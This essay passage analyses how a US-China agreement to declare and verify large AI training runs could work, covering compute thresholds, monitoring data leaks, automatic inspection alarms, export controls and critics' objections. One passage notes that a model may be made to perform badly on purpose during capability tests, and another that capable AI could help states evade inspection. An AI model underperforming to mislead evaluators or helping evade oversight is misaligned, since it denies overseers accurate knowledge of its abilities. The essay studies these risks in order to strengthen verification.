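| 0 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 33,000 |
| 2 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,700 |
| 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |

After two years, the run would be well below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. After four, it would need so few chips that Baker and colleagues' methods might miss it. A treaty could lower the threshold each year, but inspectors would then have to cover more sites, including smaller ones. The rate could also rise if AI systems automate research, or fall if a treaty slows research down.

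*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses the second possibility by asking how governments could check limits on research itself. They could monitor the chips researchers need to test their ideas and the few people who can advance the most capable systems. Automating research would make this monitoring less effective, because a government could do the work with fewer experts.

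Baker and colleagues think verification could cover the most advanced AI systems while governments prepare defences against capabilities that will later become widely available. They don't expect any treaty to keep a given level of capability out of reach forever. A compute threshold can still be useful, because developers with the most compute tend to stay ahead even as everyone's algorithms improve.

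Faster progress also leaves less time to react. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need 900 days for the run in the first example. It would need 300 days if algorithms were three times as efficient, and 150 days if it also had twice as many chips. A search that takes a year would find the cluster before the run ended only in the first case.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this problem into an economic model of a pause in AI development. Two rivals can keep to the pause if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either gains from cooperating. As compute grows, a secret project catches up with the paused leader sooner, and eventually the agreement fails. In Gan's simulations, matching safety research that both sides can verify extends cooperation to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures depend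 on the model's assumptions, so they are less informative than the general finding that cheaper monitoring can prolong a pause, but not indefinitely.

### Ability that the count misses

A developer can improve a model after its main training run by training it further on a particular task or letting it do more computing before it answers. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on the main run partly because its size is sometimes a rough guide to danger and much AI policy already focuses on it, but they expect substantial danger to come from later training and from use. Once a dangerous model exists, people may need very few chips to run it. Small models already run on laptops, which inspectors cannot count.

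States could keep a model's weights in a few guarded data centres and monitor its use there. Scher and Thiergart think it could take many years to secure the weights against the most capable governments. Monitoring use this way also wouldn't work for models whose weights anyone can already download.

Testing the finished model would measure its abilities more directly than counting operations. To check that the model in use is the one that was tested, a data centre could compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and code during the test and again during use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this is one to four years away. Making the tests reliable is harder, because an evaluator may miss some of what a model can do, and a developer may make it perform badly on purpose. MIRI says that in 2026 the abilities of AI systems were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to measure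 them.

More capable AI systems could also help states evade inspection. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the methods they describe would work against AI far better than people at finding weaknesses in them.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that proving a developer used fewer than a certain number of operations does not show that its model is safe. Unlike the BWC's test of purpose, a compute threshold gives inspectors a number to check. But it can forbid a large training run that would produce a harmless model, and allow a small run on the wrong data whose model may help someone build a weapon.

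## Whether the objections hold for AI compute

A modest agreement makes a good test of these arguments. Suppose the United States and China each promise to declare in advance any training run above a fixed number of operations, and to let the other monitor it. Each government would get warning of the other's largest runs, and both could still train models as large as they liked. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, builds his August 2026 article around this case.

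In Daley's version, national law would oblige AI laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters to keep records that they could not secretly alter. A secretariat run by both governments would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for managed access if the records and inventories did not match. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

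### Whether either side would comply unchecked

The United States accepted the BWC without inspectors partly because it thought biological weapons were of little use. Neither the US nor the Chinese government thinks that about AI. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after meeting President Xi in November 2026, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

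What a state gains by hiding a run is surprise. Let W be the value to a state of its rival's declarations, V the value of a lead that lasts, and m the chance that keeping a run secret secures such a lead. If hiding a run put an end to the rival's declarations, secrecy would pay when

mV > W

If V is 100 and W is 2, a government gains from secrecy whenever m is above 2 per cent, so it can think a lasting lead very unlikely and still prefer to hide its runs. Without monitoring, the temptation is greater, because a cheater keeps receiving the other side's declarations unless a spy or defector exposes it.

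Daley accepts that his case depends on this judgement. He expects both states to want mutual warning only if neither thinks a small lead will last. A leader that expects a lasting advantage has no incentive to join.

National law might secure some compliance without foreign monitors. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), that it would do so only on the American side. They say American companies would mostly obey a treaty because courts enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own side did not. They are probably right about American companies. But the treaty would also bind the American government, and courts can't enforce a duty to declare a secret military training run they don't know about, so China would also have reason to doubt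 American compliance.

Some writers think the United States could restrain its own companies whatever China does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so the lead would shrink less than people expect. If so, the United States does not need a treaty to regulate itself. But it would still not know what China was training, which China would have to disclose under a duty to declare.

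More information might not reassure Washington either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people there how large a lead would make a slowdown safe. Nobody had a clear answer, and American policy seemed to assume a larger lead was always better. Verification could show how far ahead the United States was, but people would still have to decide how far was enough, just as they had to decide between three inspections and seven.

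### Daley's feedback loop

Earlier writers had described the trade-off between transparency and security, and the politics of deciding how much verification is adequate. Daley's contribution is to argue that in AI each problem makes the other worse:

1. A state fears what its rival could infer from monitoring data, so it restricts the data.
2. The rival has less evidence and becomes less sure that the state is complying.
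3. Officials and legislators whose consent the treaty needs point to this doubt and demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more access, which increases the original fear.

Better AI speeds up the loop, because software that can spot a forbidden training run can also draw the conclusions Vaynman feared from harmless-looking records. A series of reports confirming compliance may show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and gaps in chip use may show how reliable a country's computing supply is. A rival that combines these records with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers could work out when the next model is due. The host also has to consider what its rival's future software will find in data stored today. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder.

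This is a plausible account of how talks could go wrong, but it leaves open how strong the loop is. Suppose a state first asks for 10 units of access, and each unit it asks for creates enough new restriction and doubt to add r further units to its demands. If r is below 1, the demands add up to

10/(1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the total is 20 units, which the host might accept. If r is 0.9, it is 100 units. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

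The INF talks suggest that r can fall, since the United States dropped its demand for "anytime, anywhere" inspections once there was a real chance that Soviet inspectors would use the same rights in American plants. Reciprocal rules therefore give a state reason to limit its own demands. This restraint should be strong in the United States, which has more large AI clusters to protect. It doesn't affect politicians who want the treaty to fail, because a demand the other side can't accept helps them.

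### Monitoring that reveals only compliance

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitors would separate the answer about compliance from everything else they could learn, and the host could check what they had collected, kept and passed on. He wants tests of how much information leaks through repeated questions and through combining the answers with other data. This kind of monitoring would resemble the imaginary inspector who reports only whether a site complies and forgets the rest.

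The remedy works best for a run that a developer has declared. The monitor needs to know whether the run matches the declaration, and recomputing samples in a secured cluster could in principle give a yes-or-no answer. Even then, the treaty has to fix the question as well as the form of the answer. If the monitor could ask whether the run exceeded any size it chose, each answer would halve the remaining range of possible sizes. Ten answers would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width, and the monitor would know the run's size almost exactly.

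A duty to declare also reveals information by design, because governments must disclose that a large run is coming, and roughly when, for the declaration to provide warning. After a year or two, China could work out from these notices how fast each American company was moving, and the United States could do the same with Chinese companies. No filter can remove this information, because it is what the two sides would have agreed to exchange. A government that can't accept this disclosure would have to reject the treaty.

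Filtering helps least in the search for undeclared runs. To find out whether a building contains a secret cluster, a monitor has to learn something about what is inside. The owner could report through a filter that none of its chips were doing forbidden work, but the monitor would first have to be sure that the filter covered every chip. That requires inventories, power records and perhaps a visit, and these reveal a country's computing strength.

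There is little evidence so far that filtering would work. Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he says it doesn't show that filtering would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state. A filter also can't stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources, and Daley hopes only to slow the loop.

His other proposal deals with exaggerated doubts. Experts would test possible ways of cheating under assumptions both sides had agreed on, disclose who paid for the work, and have others repeat it. For sensitive methods, a panel trusted by both sides would publish its conclusions and their margin of error but keep the details secret. An international group of scientists spent two decades on similar tests for a nuclear test ban before governments used its ideas in the CTBT. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter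 rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with unofficial or parallel national exercises.

Chinese and Western researchers have started some of the unofficial work. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and discuss how the two countries could develop tools that both trust. They add that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

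The lack of mature tools matters more for a duty to declare than for a complete halt. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that governments could enforce a pause today by shutting data centres down and monitoring them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. A treaty that permits training can't rely on a shutdown, because the chips stay on and someone has to check what they are running.

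### Alarms that need no accuser

Challenge inspections under the CWC went unused for decades, partly because a government had to accuse another in public. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes a way to avoid this problem for AI. The paper came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026 for arms-control professionals, young researchers and students. Under the proposal, a permanent network would monitor electricity grids, chip exports, cloud use and any data companies volunteered. An unusual pattern would automatically trigger an inspection, so no state would have to accuse another. Inspectors would also make routine visits to the largest sites and respond to requests from members.

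The team drew on 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. International bodies supplied the inspectors in 47 per cent of the multilateral arrangements but 5 per cent of the bilateral ones, and they used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The team therefore recommends a new international organisation modelled on the OPCW, with continuous monitoring as its main task. However, the figures show which arrangements governments chose, without measuring how well they worked. They also suggest that the United States and China, in a pact between the two of them, would inspect each other's sites instead of using an international body.

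Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states don't request challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful patron. This applies only partly to Syria, since Russia probably could not have won the vote to stop an inspection there. It applies even less to the United States and China, because neither is too weak to accuse the other. An automatic alarm would still help them by letting inspectors visit without a formal accusation, as the INF Treaty's yearly inspection quotas did.

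The price is false alarms. A data centre's power use can jump because a new product is popular or because engineers are testing repairs. Suppose the network checks 400 large data centres once a month and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them each time. That makes

400 × 12 × 0.01 = 48

false alarms a year. If there is one secret run a year and the network has an 80 per cent chance of flagging it, fewer than one in 60 alarms will be genuine. If each visit stops 100,000 chips for two days, and an hour on one chip is worth $2, a visit costs $9.6 million and the false alarms cost about $460 million a year. Companies might worry more about what 48 teams of inspectors would see.

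The burden would also be unequal. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. If false alarms are spread in the same proportion, about 45 of the 48 would fall on the United States. A company could also deliberately raise its power use so gradually that a secret run looks normal, or set off so many alarms that inspectors stop taking them seriously. And the network would collect the kind of data that drives Daley's loop.

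Someone therefore has to screen the alarms, and the Uppsala team leaves open how sensitive they should be. A vote would not work with only two members. If both had to approve an inspection, the suspect could veto it, and if both had to agree to stop one, the other side could never lose. A technical secretariat could instead follow fixed steps:

1. When an alarm sounds, software seals the site's logs and saved models.
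2. The operator has 48 hours to explain what happened.
3. The secretariat tests the explanation remotely, for example by recomputing part of the work.
4. If doubts remain, inspectors visit unless experts from both countries agree that the alarm was false.

If steps 2 and 3 clear nine in ten false alarms and let one in ten real violators go, about five innocent sites a year will get a visit, and roughly one visit in eight will find a violation. The delay is acceptable because a 90-day run can't finish in two days and nobody can quickly empty a hall of 100,000 chips. But someone can copy a finished model within hours. Daley says that finding a run after its model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning. He wants monitoring during the run and penalties that can increase in stages, from extra inspections to losing access to the other side's market.

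Finding independent people to do the screening would be hard. According to the Uppsala team, inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who hopes to work for a company later may be reluctant to reject its explanation.

### A pact of two and the states that host data centres

A ban on landmines does some good with each new member, even if the great powers stay out. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, also from the Uppsala sprint (Wan, Tefera and colleagues), recommends going ahead without them on autonomous weapons too. It cites the ban on cluster munitions, which 111 states signed without the United States, Russia or China. This approach would achieve little for training compute unless the states with the chips joined, because a hundred states without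 large computing clusters would have nothing to declare.

That favours starting with the United States and China. A small pact is quicker to negotiate, and no third state can block it, whereas any of 44 states can block the CTBT. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also centres on a coalition led by the United States and China, but it goes much further by restricting the scale of training and dangerous research.

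But two members can't monitor chips in other countries. Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules on 16 November 2026 to stop this. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. If a treaty covered only training runs on American and Chinese soil, a developer from either country could avoid it by renting chips in Malaysia. Daley also says a real agreement would need the cooperation of states that host chips and cloud services.

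Such states have little reason of their own to join. A host that trains no large models gains little from warning, so in the earlier condition for joining, the treaty's value b might be 0.3 and the extra assurance g 0.1. Inspectors might drive away customers who value secrecy, so the cost v might be 0.6. The total is then −0.2, and the host stays out. If joining were the only way to buy advanced chips, and that access were worth 1 to the host, the total would rise to 0.8 and the host would join. The CWC's limits on trading chemicals with non-members work the same way.

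The condition works only if non-members can't buy good chips or computing time elsewhere, and China would like to offer an alternative. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi has offered to help developing countries develop AI and has proposed a shared cloud platform for BRICS countries. If the United States alone made chips conditional on inspection, a host could turn to China. Both countries could impose the same condition if they belonged to the treaty, so the bilateral pact has to come first, even if the aim is a treaty with many members.

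A state that joins to get chips may not care much about the rules. It would have to let inspectors count chips and audit cloud customers, and it might need money and training to do its share of the work. Members would also have to share their findings with it. Otherwise, it would be policing its customers for the benefit of two larger powers.

Verification is probably not the main thing that would keep the United States and China out of an agreement. If a government values secrecy about its own training runs more than warning of its rival's, it will reject the duty to declare them, however light the inspections. States with threatened borders rejected the mine ban for a similar reason.

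### Companies, armies and chips abroad

The conflict with domestic law is sharper for AI than it was for chemicals, because private companies do most of the work that a treaty would cover. The US government couldn't yet make all the declarations a treaty would require. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, explains that no US federal law obliges AI developers to report dangerous capabilities or safety incidents. The main federal centre for testing AI has a yearly budget of just $15 million. China's government has much more power over companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies. Many of the best Chinese experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models.

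Each country would therefore need a domestic law first. In the United States, an automatic alarm might help with the constitutional problem, because an administrative warrant requires a neutral plan, and a rule that treats every data centre alike looks like one. A criminal search warrant would be harder to get, because in the example above only about one alarm in eight would be genuine, even after screening. Congress could also require the owners of large clusters to consent to visits.

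The US government can already act quickly against a single company. In a longer version of their article, Dodge and Hochberg describe a June 2026 letter in which the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls. Anthropic then withdrew them from public release. But the government's power over a company doesn't give foreign inspectors any right to enter its buildings.

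Military work creates a more serious problem. If a treaty exempts it, a violator can call any run military. If a treaty includes it, inspectors will see how an army uses AI. One compromise is to exempt sealed military clusters but limit their size. With the chips and utilisation of the earlier example, one chip performs about 1.26 × 10²² operations a year, so a run of 10²⁶ would take

10²⁶ / (1.26 × 10²²) ≈ 7,900 chips

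a whole year. Inspectors could count the chips at such a site without looking at their work. The limit would have to cover all of a country's exempt sites together, and it would have to shrink as algorithms improved. Armed forces would probably find it too small. In September 2026 the US secretary of war announced a new command for autonomous warfare, according to Frudd.

Several states can claim authority over the same training run when it uses a foreign-owned cloud. If an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, Malaysia has authority over the site, the United States over the owner and China over the customer. If a treaty made none of them clearly responsible, each might leave the declaration to the others. The simplest rule is to require the owner of the chips to declare the run, because it can measure how much computing they do, and to require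 the developer to add up the compute from its runs in different places. Inspectors would still need Malaysia's consent to enter.

The complaint about equality applies to control over chips abroad. Chips that can be monitored or switched off remotely would give their maker's government power over the buyer. China already objects to American export rules, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the November rule, according to HeadTopics. It is unlikely to accept American chips as a neutral way to monitor compute. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that China is also ordering few of the older chips Washington still lets it buy while it tries to develop its own. Monitoring devices that both countries had designed and tested together would be easier to accept.

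The imaginary inspector would ease the worry about military and trade secrets, but he would still need a US law granting him access, the host's permission in Malaysia, and equal rights in both countries.

### The case that AI does not fit arms control

Dodge and Hochberg reject the whole idea. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping them, and that AI is not a weapon but a general technology that supports everything else. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. What states compete over is computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg say that none of these suits inspection or ceilings. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the middle part of the article, where these arguments appear, from ideas developed in a conversation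 with one of them.)

The legal brief example is a good argument against a treaty that tries to control how people use a model, but it doesn't apply to a duty to declare training runs. Computing time is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, and both can be counted, though with errors. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) argues that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

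Their second argument is that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because a slowdown would help it catch up. They compare China with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet Union. Others share some of their distrust. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that critics expect Beijing to use talks as a cover for complaints about export controls, and that the only earlier round, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress.

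The risk of cheating is a reason to verify a treaty, and it counts against signing only if verification would fail. Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty are weak evidence that it would, because other governments knew about the breaches and chose not to act, as Dodge and Hochberg themselves say. A duty to declare training runs does not slow anyone down, so China could not use it to catch up in the way Dodge and Hochberg describe.

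China's shortage of chips would make its cheating easier to detect. Suppose the United States has 16 million advanced chips and China has 1 million, the ratio that 80,000 Hours gives. A secret run on 50,000 chips would use 5 per cent of China's total but only 0.3 per cent of America's. Inspectors who could account for 98 per cent of each country's chips would notice the missing Chinese chips but not the American ones. This advantage disappears if China has many uncounted chips that it smuggled in, made secretly or rents abroad.

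Dodge and Hochberg have good evidence that this could happen. In 2025, Singapore charged three men with misstating the destination of servers that allegedly contained restricted chips. A Reuters review of more than 50 tender documents found that at least eleven Chinese organisations had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. A treaty's chip inventory would have the same gaps.

But the same objections apply to their own policy. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, tools, software and cloud access, and they cite estimates that the West's control over these supplies could last five to ten years. To enforce that, governments would have to trace chips after sale and find out who rents them, as they would under a treaty. If tracing works well enough for export controls, it would provide much of what is needed to verify a treaty. The two policies differ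 more in what they offer China than in the monitoring they need, since strict denial gives Beijing no reason to open its data centres.

Their case is most persuasive on American motives. If the United States has a large lead and believes it will last, it has little to gain from exchanging warnings with China. Daley, who favours verification, says the same about any country with such a lead.

### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

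The United States and China have agreed to talk, and the idea of an official dialogue came out of the Beijing summit in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that China formally announced the dialogue, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. Their early aims also differed. AI Safety in China reports that Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, while the Chinese ambassador spoke of a "race to the top" on safety.

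American and Chinese teams discussed AI again in September (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026), shortly before Xi visited the White House. After the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two sides also agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other.

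Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. He did not promise that either country would check the other's tests. The incident channel also depends on information that companies do not now supply in either country, as Delo's article explains.

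Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it will work. According to the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi's public position is that the two countries should cooperate to keep AI under human control.

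Trump's position is less clear. At the Shenzhen summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd reports. A bilateral duty to declare large training runs could count as either. If it were a treaty, it would also need a two-thirds majority in the US Senate.

As of early December 2026, neither the US nor China appears to have accepted inspection of its AI training by the other, or a duty to declare training runs. What they have accepted is what Wan and colleagues, in their study of 128 arms-control agreements, call "consultation", in which the parties can raise concerns but have no binding way to settle them. Wan and colleagues rank it below both self-reporting and independent verification. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit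 in Miami.
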